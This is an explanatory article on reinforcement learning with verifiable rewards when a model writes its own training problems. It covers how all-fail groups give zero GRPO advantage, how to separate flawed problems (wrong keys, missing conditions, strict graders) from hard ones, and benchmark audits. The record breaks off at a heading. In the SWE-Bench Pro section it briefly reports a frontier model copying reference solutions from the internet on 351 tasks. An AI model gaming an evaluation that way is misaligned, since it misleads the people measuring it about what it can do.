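# When Every Attempt at a Generated Training Problem Fails: Telling Flawed Problems from Hard Ones

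## How a model trains on problems it writes, and why every attempt may fail

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program compares the result with a stored answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how a family of open language models was trained. That project gave a fixed reward to each response with a verifiably correct answer and nothing to the others. Its mathematics problems came from two published collections, GSM8K and MATH, which together supplied about 15,000 questions.

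In some newer systems, a model also writes the problems it trains on, which makes failure harder to interpret. When a model fails a textbook exercise in all eight attempts, the exercise is probably too hard for it. A problem written by a model may instead have no answer, or its stored answer may be wrong, and the training log would show the same eight zeros.

### From eight attempts to eight advantages

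*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem that its system wrote, "How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares?" The system started from the easier question of how many positive divisors 6! has. The number 10! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, which factors as 2^8·3^4·5^2·7. A divisor is a perfect square when every prime in it has an even exponent, so the exponent of 2 can be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, that of 3 can be 0, 2 or 4, that of 5 can be 0 or 2, and that of 7 can only be 0. This gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 30 such divisors.

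The model in training, the solver, receives the question and writes several attempts, say eight. Each attempt consists of reasoning followed by a final answer. The attempts differ because the solver picks its words partly at random. A grader, usually a short program, extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference answer, or key, which here is 30. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The solver's pass rate on the problem is the probability that a single attempt earns a 1, and the share of successes among the eight attempts estimates it.

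A learning algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes in the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. For G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt (the word fragments in which the model writes) more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

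Suppose two of the eight attempts reach 30. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, the advantages are 2.65 and −0.38. Training therefore reinforces each correct attempt more strongly when fewer attempts succeed.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. The numerator and the standard deviation below it are then both 0 for every attempt, which leaves the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementations and sets the advantage to zero. Other versions, such as the one in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), add a small constant ε to the denominator, and 0/ε is also zero. The update multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so the solver learns nothing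 from eight failures, or from eight successes. Many training runs also include a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that this penalty still acts when the advantages are zero, but it contains no information about whether 30 was right.

The same obstacle arises with simpler methods. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tune a model on its own solutions that match the answer key, and they keep only tasks where one to seven of eight attempts match. An all-fail problem, one on which no sampled attempt matches, falls outside this range and provides no solutions to train on.

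One exception is the method in *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), which gives every attempt in an all-fail group a negative advantage, with a milder penalty on tokens where the model was uncertain. It beat GRPO by up to 8.61 percentage points in accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Le, Jeon and colleagues trained on published problem collections, though, and their method assumes the answer key is correct. If the key for the 10! problem wrongly read 60, the method would penalize eight correct derivations of 30.

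### Adding a proposer

A system that writes its own problems adds a second role, the proposer, also called the setter or the challenger. In some systems the proposer is a separate model. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), for example, describes R-Zero as training a challenger and a solver separately. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. For the simplest of its three task types, the loop runs as follows.

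1. The proposer receives a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short Python program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If it finishes without an error, its output becomes the key.
3. The same model, now in the role of solver, sees the program and the input and predicts the output, several times over.
4. Python compares each prediction with the key, and the result determines the solver's reward.
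5. The share of correct predictions determines the proposer's reward, and a joint update trains the model in both roles.

Zhao and colleagues want tasks that are difficult but still teach the solver something, so they set the proposer's reward to 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or to 0 if the solver always or never solves the task. A task solved in one of eight attempts therefore gets a reward of 0.875, while a task solved in none gets 0.

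The 10! problem is a question in words, with no program attached whose output could serve as the key. Either the proposer has to write the key itself, or the system has to derive one from the solver's answers, for instance by taking the most frequent. Both routes can produce a wrong key. Some systems therefore add a verifier, a program or a further model that judges the problem and its key separately from the solver's attempts. (Much of the RLVR literature uses the same word for the grader.)

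### What all-fail problems cost

A problem that teaches nothing still takes up training time, because the solver has to write all eight attempts. Le and colleagues found that writing attempts took about half the time of each training step. In their two training runs, between 30% and 99% of the problems in a batch gave identical rewards across all attempts. *EP-GRPO* analyses a run on the MATH collection with eight attempts per problem. Groups of attempts with identical rewards appeared in 58.77% of that run's 16,882 steps and used more than 46 million tokens. The share grew from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

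These figures combine problems that are too hard with problems that are too easy. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that all G attempts at a problem earn the same reward as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the pass rate. This chance is high when p is near 0 or 1. On hard material, most groups with identical rewards are all failures. In the larger of Le and colleagues' two runs, the solver at first solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch. Methods that discard uninformative groups and resample until the batch is full had to draw roughly fifty times as many problems.

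The proposer's reward is a second reason for concern. If the reward rises as the pass rate falls, then, as Lai and colleagues observe, an invalid problem that nobody can solve receives the maximum. *Absolute Zero* prevents this by giving no reward when every attempt fails, but the same rule would also give no reward for a sound problem just beyond the solver's ability. The rule would also still reward some problems with wrong answer keys. If the 10! problem had the key 60 and one attempt in eight reached 60 by mistake, the proposer would receive a reward of 0.875.

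That one slip also changes what the solver learns. A wrong key that no attempt produces only wastes compute, as Yang and colleagues explain, but when an attempt matches the key, the solver is rewarded for the error. Under the GRPO formula, the attempt that ends in 60 gets an advantage of 2.65, and the seven that correctly end in 30 get −0.38 each. Because the solver changes throughout training, a key that was harmless in the first week can start to do damage later, even if the problem stays the same.

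Deleting every all-fail problem would avoid this, but it would also remove the problems the solver can learn most from. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) worked on problems that a small model almost never solved. They gave the model the opening of a correct solution in some of its attempts, so that a few succeeded and training could reinforce them. The model then solved 10% more problems in a hard training set, including when it worked without the hint.

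### Six causes, one record

The 10! problem can produce eight zeros in at least six ways. The solver sees the same words in every row of the table.

| Cause | Key | How the eight attempts end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 60 | 30, every time |
| Missing condition: the proposer meant even divisors only | 24 | 30, every time |
| Grader rejects a correct answer | 30 | "thirty", every time |
| Length limit | 30 | No final answer |
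| Misconception common to all attempts | 30 | 60, every time |
| Problem beyond a weak solver | 30 | Assorted wrong numbers |

Mistakenly allowing the exponent of 7 to be 0 or 1 is enough to produce the wrong key, because the count becomes 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60. Widely used datasets contain such errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded mathematical reasoning.

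In the second row, the proposer did the arithmetic correctly. An even square divisor needs an exponent of 2, 4, 6 or 8 on the prime 2, which leaves 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possibilities. But the proposer left the word "even" out of the problem statement, so a solver that correctly answers the question as written will never match the answer key. Other omissions leave a question with no answer. If the proposer had written n! without giving a value for n, the solver could only guess or reply with a formula.

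Graders reject correct work more often than one might expect. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based grader had marked wrong and had two language models check them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct, and when the researchers read 200 of these, they disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, like the "thirty" in the table. Early in a training run with eight attempts per problem, the grader marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the problems. After the second check the figure was 35%, so about three in ten of the apparent total failures came from the grader. The proportion may be smaller elsewhere, because Xu and colleagues had picked problems with low measured pass rates for this run, and an overly strict grader lowers those rates.

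Graders can reject correct answers even when the solver is strong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that when rule-based graders accept an answer, they are right more than 99% of the time, but on one difficult collection they accepted only 78% of correct answers. The proportion of correct answers they accepted fell as the models under test grew stronger. Gupta and Joshi also report that grading failures tend to cluster within groups of eight attempts, though they note that problem difficulty may explain part of the clustering. Clustered errors can lead a grader to reject a whole group of correct attempts, which would rarely happen if the errors were independent.

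Every attempt has a maximum number of tokens. The number 10! has 270 positive divisors, and a solver that lists and tests them all may reach the limit before it states a total. Qu and colleagues warn that such truncation makes easy problems look hard, and they allowed attempts of up to 32,000 tokens when selecting their hard set. They also report that the same small model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in the DAPO-MATH-17K collection, even with 32 attempts each. Those attempts were limited to 16,000 tokens, so truncation may account for some of the failures.

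A solver with a misconception might count the choices for each prime by halving the exponent, rounding up and adding one. This rule gives the right count for 2, 3 and 5, whose exponents are even, but it gives two choices for 7 when there is only one. The solver's reasoning is mostly sound, but it answers 60 every time. Chauhan and colleagues deliberately created such a case by fine-tuning a model to read "the k-th smallest" as if counting started from zero. The model then gave the misread answer on 99% to 100% of samples, so almost none of its attempts could match a correct key, and a few more attempts would have changed little.

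The last row is what people usually mean by a "hard" problem. A weak solver may factor 10! wrongly, or count all 270 divisors and forget about squares, and its eight answers vary. Whether a problem is out of reach depends on which solver attempts it and when. Qu and colleagues call a problem hard when the chance of solving it even once in many attempts is near zero, and they tested up to 128 attempts. Yet ordinary training on their hard set, continued for long enough, still produced some successes on about 6% of the problems. If the pass rate is low but not zero, eight failures may also be partly bad luck.

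Depending on the cause, someone has to correct the key, restore the missing word, loosen the grader or raise the length limit. A sound problem that the solver can't yet solve is worth keeping for later or teaching with a hint. The eight zeros don't show which response is right, and the answers behind them help less than they seem to. In both the first and fifth rows, all eight attempts agree with one another and contradict the key, but the key is wrong in the first row and right in the fifth. Separating the causes takes evidence other than the failures themselves.

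## What zero successes in a fixed number of attempts shows

Even before anyone reads the attempts, a run of failures limits how high the solver's pass rate can plausibly be and raises the probability that the problem is flawed, meaning that its statement, answer key or grader is at fault. Elementary probability gives the size of both effects.

### An upper bound on the pass rate

A solver with pass rate p fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Eight straight failures therefore occur about 0.4% of the time when the pass rate is 0.5, and about 66% of the time when it is 0.05.

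The usual 95% upper bound is the pass rate at which k failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The bound is about 31% for 8 attempts, 4.6% for 64 and 0.3% for 1,024. For a large number of attempts k, it is close to 3/k, so halving it takes twice as many attempts.

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad et al., 2026) calls a problem hard when 64 samples contain no correct answer, and infers that the chance of success is extremely low. But 64 failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 4.6% (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, a group of eight attempts has about a 31% chance of containing a success, so some problems labelled hard could still teach the solver something in ordinary training.

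The bound also applies only to attempts drawn in the same way. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the GSM8K and MATH problems that each of four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, failed in six random samples. They then ran each model six more times on those problems with the randomness switched off, overwriting one of its internal activation vectors in five of the runs. Together, the six runs solved 10.3% to 22.9% of the failed problems, depending on the model and dataset. The first six failures therefore had not shown that these problems were beyond the model, though six more ordinary samples would probably have solved some of them too, because six failures allow a pass rate of up to 39%.

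Attempts pooled from several models are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models five runs each at tasks that require a chain of requests to web services. All 95 runs failed on 18 of the 226 chained tasks. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3.1%, but runs of one model tend to fail together, as do models with a common origin. Wan and colleagues therefore bounded the chance that a model passes at least once in its five runs. This bound is 14.6% if each model counts as one observation, and 34.8% if only the roughly seven independent training pipelines behind the models are counted.

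Even a tight bound on the success rate would not have explained why the models failed those 18 tasks. Each task has a reference solution that passes the grader, so all of them are solvable, but the instructions leave out steps that the grader checks. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the omissions or the models' limits caused the failures.

### The probability that the problem is flawed

An out-of-reach problem and a flawed one both have a pass rate near zero, so an upper bound on the pass rate can't separate them. The probability that an all-fail problem is flawed also depends on how common flaws are. Let e be the share of the proposer's problems that are flawed, and assume for now that no attempt at a flawed problem passes. Then every flawed problem is all-fail, so flawed all-fail problems make up a share e of the collection.

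The remaining share, 1 − e, consists of valid problems with various pass rates. A valid problem with pass rate p fails k times with probability (1 − p)^k. The average of this quantity over all valid problems, written E[(1 − p)^k], is the fraction of them that end up all-fail. Dividing the flawed all-fail problems by all the all-fail problems gives

P(flawed | 0 of k) = e / (e + (1 − e)·E[(1 − p)^k])

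The average in the denominator equals 1 − pass@k, where pass@k is the standard benchmark score for solving a problem at least once in k attempts (*More Bang for the Buck*, 2026).

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% and about 20% for published datasets, so e could plausibly be about that large. Grading errors add to e only when the grader rejects every correct attempt. A grader that rejects half of them at random just halves the pass rate. But a grader could realistically reject a whole group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors within groups of eight attempts, so the eight gradings carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

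To illustrate the formula, suppose a proposer writes 1,000 problems. Of these, 200 are flawed, 100 are valid but out of reach (p = 0), 200 are valid with p = 0.05, and 500 are valid with p = 0.5. The table shows the number of problems on which every attempt fails.

| Attempts per problem | Flawed | Out of reach | Solvable, but unlucky | Flawed share of all-fail problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 440 | 27% |
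| 8 | 200 | 100 | 135 | 46% |
| 64 | 200 | 100 | 8 | 65% |
| No limit | 200 | 100 | 0 | 67% |

More attempts bring the "unlucky" column toward zero but don't change the two columns before it. Going from 8 to 64 attempts raises the flawed share by 19 percentage points, but unlimited further attempts would add only about two more. One in three all-fail problems would still be sound, and more attempts by the same solver couldn't show which ones.

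Real pass rates seldom leave such a clean gap between 0 and 0.05. On some benchmarks the share of unsolved problems falls only as a power of k, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this requires pass rates to be concentrated near zero in a distribution that also follows a power law. With an exponent of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, going from 8 to 64 attempts removes a little under half of the valid all-fail problems that the model would eventually solve, compared with 94% in the table. On such a benchmark, no clear boundary separates hard problems from those that are "out of reach", and which ones count as out of reach depends on how many attempts someone is willing to run.

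### When flawed problems pass

The assumption that flawed problems never pass is too strong. A solver may reach a wrong key through a mistake of its own, or guess the reading that the proposer had in mind. If q is the rate at which attempts at a flawed problem pass, the formula becomes

P(flawed | 0 of k) = e·E[(1 − q)^k] / (e·E[(1 − q)^k] + (1 − e)·E[(1 − p)^k])

where the first average runs over the flawed problems and the second over the valid ones.

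Suppose that 50 of the 200 flawed problems in the example have a wrong key that the solver matches in one attempt out of eight, as with the key of 60 for the 10! problem. After eight attempts, only about 17 of those 50 are still all-fail. The flawed share drops from 46% to 42%, and its ceiling drops from 67% to 60%. This apparent improvement occurs only because about 33 problems with wrong keys have moved into the set that the solver trains on.

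A single success is evidence that a problem is sound, but weaker evidence than one might hope, because models do pass flawed tasks in practice. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited software repair tasks in which hidden tests grade each fix. They took tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model had failed eight times and gave the model 16 more attempts with a larger budget. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79.2% had a test that rejects correct fixes, but so did 34.4% of the tasks that the model now solved.

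Changing a problem's format can make this worse. Chen and colleagues make hard problems easier by, for example, offering four possible answers, one of which is the key. If the key is wrong, a solver that guesses will still match it about a quarter of the time.

### Why the same zero means more from a stronger solver

With unlimited attempts, the only valid problems that still fail are those out of the solver's reach. If these make up a share u of the whole collection, and flawed problems never pass, the flawed share of failures can rise no higher than e / (e + u). In the example, this limit is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. If a stronger solver attempts the same 1,000 problems and only 20 valid ones are out of its reach, the limit rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or 91%, so a total failure is much stronger evidence of a flaw.

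This is why eight zeros from a 4-billion-parameter model and eight zeros from a frontier model call for different conclusions. Take the DAPO-MATH-17K collection, more than half of which defeated the small model that Qu and colleagues tested. If 11% of that collection were flawed, and the model failed on all of it, flaws would still account for at most 22% of the failures. A frontier model that failed on only 12% of the same problems would be in the opposite position: the same flaws could account for 92% of its failures. (Both the 11% and the 12% are assumptions made for the comparison.)

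*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from small models' failures, shows the low end of this range. It includes 41 competition-style problems that eleven open models of up to 8 billion parameters all failed in 1,024 attempts each, which is more than 11,000 failures per problem. On each of the 41, at least one of two stronger OpenAI models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, had matched the answer key within two attempts. A chance match is unlikely because the answers are whole numbers, so these matches are much stronger evidence about the keys than the 11,000 failures are. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already discarded every problem on which neither stronger model matched the key, so the remaining 41 can't show how many of the small models' failures came from wrong keys.

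Results on generated problems also suggest that a model can fail many tasks that are not flawed. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a large set of programming tasks written by models, with tests to grade the solutions. R1-0528, an open model from DeepSeek, passed fewer than 20% of the tests on 13.12% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5-High did that badly on 3.07%. *X-Coder* treats the stronger model's failures as a practical sign of flawed tasks. If all of that 3.07% are flawed, and R1-0528 also did that badly on them, flaws would explain less than a quarter of R1-0528's worst results. Some of the 3.07% may not be flawed, because a still stronger model might solve them.

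### Why selecting for difficulty collects errors

Anyone who keeps only the problems that a solver fails is using the formula as a filter. *SABRE* (2026) describes a system that generates questions about images and keeps those that one model answers wrongly. It warns that this filter measures difficulty, not validity, so a person has to verify every question that survives.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how strongly such filters concentrate errors, using image classifiers in place of problem solvers. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images suit this test because people have relabelled them twice. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the images that one standard classifier misses, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers miss. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a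 factor of about 1.4. Only 11% of the final group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the hard images a benchmark builder would want.

Guo writes the relationship as θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of images that survive the filter, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and θ is the share of survivors with a wrong label. This is the general formula above in different notation, and setting c to 1 gives the version in which flawed items never pass. Guo's figures imply that c was only about a fifth on ImageNet, because for the rest of the wrongly labelled images, at least one of the 66 classifiers predicted the wrong label the image had been given.

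The same study also supports the point that failures by stronger solvers are better evidence of a flaw. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the best classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled image. Only 0.8% of the labels in the set are wrong. The strictest filters built from those classifiers left 13 to 36 images, and about half of these were mislabelled. The error rate among them was therefore about 60 times that of the full set, compared with 5.5 times on ImageNet.

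A later check can undo the concentration. The builders of ImageNet-A, another benchmark made from classifier failures, had people pick out clear images after the filtering. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet. In a training loop, e can rise over time if the proposer earns rewards for failures.

### What the wrong answers can add

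The calculation so far uses only the number of failures, but the answers themselves also help distinguish a flawed problem from a hard one. Eight scattered answers suggest that the solver has no reliable method. Eight identical answers that differ from the key make a wrong key more likely, because correct derivations all reach the same answer, while mistakes usually lead to different ones.

How much more likely depends on how often answers agree on flawed problems and how often they agree on valid ones. In the invented example, 200 flawed and 235 valid problems remain unsolved after eight attempts, so 46% of the failures are flawed. Suppose the answers agree on 60% of the flawed problems and 10% of the valid ones. Then 84% of the problems with agreeing answers are flawed. If common misconceptions produce agreement on 30% of the valid problems instead, that share is only 63%. The failures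 alone aren't enough to determine which rates apply, so someone has to check a sample of the problems by other means.

Scattered answers don't show that a problem is sound either. Under the more favourable of those two assumptions, 27% of the problems without agreement are still flawed. If a question is missing a condition, the solver may have to guess, and its guesses will vary as they would on a problem that is too hard.

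*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the answer keys of several statistics exams with models' consensus answers and reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. Two answers in the key to a high-school exam were wrong. The other reviewed questions were difficult, relied on images, or referred to other questions that the models could not see.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value for a problem. Agreement would also mislead with the model that Chauhan and colleagues trained to misread a phrase.

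## Audits of tasks that strong models kept failing

To learn how often total failure means a task is flawed, someone has to check the failed tasks. The most thorough checks so far have been of benchmarks, the test sets that developers use to compare models. People wrote most benchmark tasks, so the error rates may not carry over to model-written problems. But benchmark auditors have strong solvers, repeated attempts and experts who can spend hours on a task, which few training loops have.

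### Hidden tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of programming tasks drawn from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with, and the code as it stood before their fix. The model has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that grade it. Some of these tests failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and made SWE-bench Verified from 500 that seemed sound.

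Many of the 500 tasks were still flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 independent runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. In 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), the tests or the description had faults serious enough to make the task extremely hard or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

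Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had over-strict tests, which accept only one way of writing the fix. Another 18.8% had tests for features the description never mentions, and 5.1% had other problems.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The person who filed the issue wanted these diagrams to use type hints, which give the intended type of a value in Python code. For example, if a class had an argument `a` with the hint `str`, the diagram should show `a : String`. A programmer could add this in many ways. The original developers wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the name is not in the issue. If a model puts the same logic somewhere else, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in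 the file. The grader then records a failure even though the fix works, so 64 such fixes would all score zero.

In a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the original fix resolved three separate issues with one function. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

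The 59.4% figure is for tasks that o3 did not "consistently" solve over 64 runs, including tasks it may have solved in many of those runs. The flawed share may well be higher among the tasks that o3 never solved, but OpenAI doesn't break the 138 tasks down by number of successes.

A smaller review from the previous year, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), looked only at the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved. Brand and Denain checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They meant this as an upper estimate and applied a strict standard, counting one task as invalid because the issue mentions only negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes. From these results they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. The 82 flawed tasks from the later review already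 make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so even this deliberately strict review missed many faults. Part of the difference may come from the number of engineers who read the tasks, since each additional reader might notice that a test depends on something the issue leaves out.

### Success from memory

OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions this parameter and correctly dates it to around Django 4.1, but that information comes from Django's release notes, not from the task. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for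 certain tasks.

A pass therefore doesn't show that a task is sound, even when the solver neither guessed nor made a lucky mistake. A newly generated problem has no published solution, so a solver can't pass it by remembering one.

### SWE-Bench Pro, audited and repaired

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, 731 of them public. Within eight months, the share of these that the best models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents ran the code and investigated each task, with a researcher making the final judgment, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the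 public tasks. The other review, in which five engineers examined each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults in those tasks. The audit also found tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes them. Failure counts can never reveal this flaw, because such a task would look like an ordinary success in a training log. The engineers judged it to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agent review gave it.

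*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired the benchmark, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This share is much higher than OpenAI's 30% partly because it includes 228 repairs to the grading setup or to facts about the environment, such as limiting a test run to the relevant part of a project so that it doesn't run out of memory. The 141 tasks whose tests required something the instructions never stated are a closer match for the flaws in the earlier audits. In one, the instructions said to fall back on a folder's name. Two of the four agent setups did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The repair added a sentence saying to remove the ending.

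Dan and colleagues validated each repaired instruction by giving it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. The engineer wrote a solution from the text alone, and they went ahead with the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Flags from the AI-assisted audits also needed checking. Engineers reviewed the 200 tasks that those audits flagged and left 43 unchanged.

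Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, all but four, which shows that hardly any of them were beyond a strong model. The rise from 80.3% doesn't measure the effect of the flaws, because the models are newer, the repaired instructions contain more information and 89 of the worst tasks are gone. The repair work also showed that successes can be misleading. One frontier model had copied the reference solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and with access blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

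### Physics questions that failed five times

Neither of OpenAI's audits singled out total failures, and Brand and Denain pooled the results of five systems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation in training, where a single solver fails every attempt. Ansari, Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by academic experts, and stopped at the first answer the grader accepted. The grader accepted no answer on 98 questions. Physicists then read each of those questions with its answer key and the model's response. They blamed a defective question or key in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in only 8.

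One of the wrong keys was for a question about the apparent angles between four distant stars, which asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key was −√2, which is impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The reviewer traced the error to an arithmetic slip in the last step of an otherwise sound derivation, which should have ended in 2 − √2, the answer the model gave.

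The grader caused most of the failures on PHYBench, a set of physics problems that reach Olympiad level. Out of 100 questions, 56 had no accepted answer after five attempts. The reviewers attributed 40 of these to the grader, 13 to the question or key, and 3 to the model. In one problem, four balls rest against each other and a rope holds the lower three together. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the key was √6·P/18. These are equal, but the grader compares the form of two expressions and gave the answer no credit.

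Two features of the review raise the share of flaws. A defective question counted as the benchmark's fault even if the model's physics was also wrong. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment by an AI system, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and disagreed on 24, including 13 over whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. Even if the model was to blame in all 13, flaws and grading errors would still account for at least 77 of the 98 failures.

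The physicists never examined the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right, but on two other benchmarks they reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered. They found flaws in 21 of 56 problems from CritPt, a collection of research-level challenges, and in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol had at least one accepted answer in four attempts on 36 of those 50 questions. Only 14 were total failures, so checking only those would have missed at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions. Many of these flaws are unstated assumptions, which a strong model can often guess.

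### An audit with comparison groups

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) audits medical exam questions and reports flaws separately for those that models failed and those they solved. Twelve models answered each of 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks once, and all twelve missed 107 of them. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the answer keys for those 107, mixed with 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 random ones that all twelve had solved. It saw only the question, the options and the key, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined every objection, and an objection counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

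| Questions | Audited | Objection upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve, with eight or more models choosing the same other answer | 94 | 59 | 63% |
| Missed by all twelve, without such agreement | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| Solved by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0% |

In total, 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed (61%) had a doubtful key. That is more than four times the share among the disputed questions, so total failure helped identify doubtful keys here. The auditor judged the key plainly wrong in only 18 of the 65 cases and outdated in one. In 22 others, another option was just as defensible, and in the remaining 24 the question was ambiguous or otherwise defective. One question asks whether a certain index "alone" is an adequate measure of the outcome for stroke patients. The key is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

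Agreement among the models added little. The difference between 63% and 46% could easily be due to chance, because only 13 questions lacked agreement. At least eight models chose the same wrong answer in 91% of the questions with a doubtful key, but also in 83% of the missed questions whose key held up, so agreement hardly separates the two groups. This isn't very surprising, since the questions had at most four options and the models learned from much of the same text. Agreement may be more telling for free-form answers, where mistakes can differ more.

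The auditor was a language model, and no physician checked its verdicts. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models trained on overlapping data can share a mistake. If the auditor shared a misconception with the twelve models, it would reject correct keys on questions they had all missed, which would inflate the 61% without affecting the 0%. The 0% is also uncertain, because finding no objections in 60 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.9%, by the bound from the previous section. The twelve models solved 1,448 questions unanimously, so that group could contain about 70 doubtful keys, more than the 65 among the total failures.

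### What the missing groups could change

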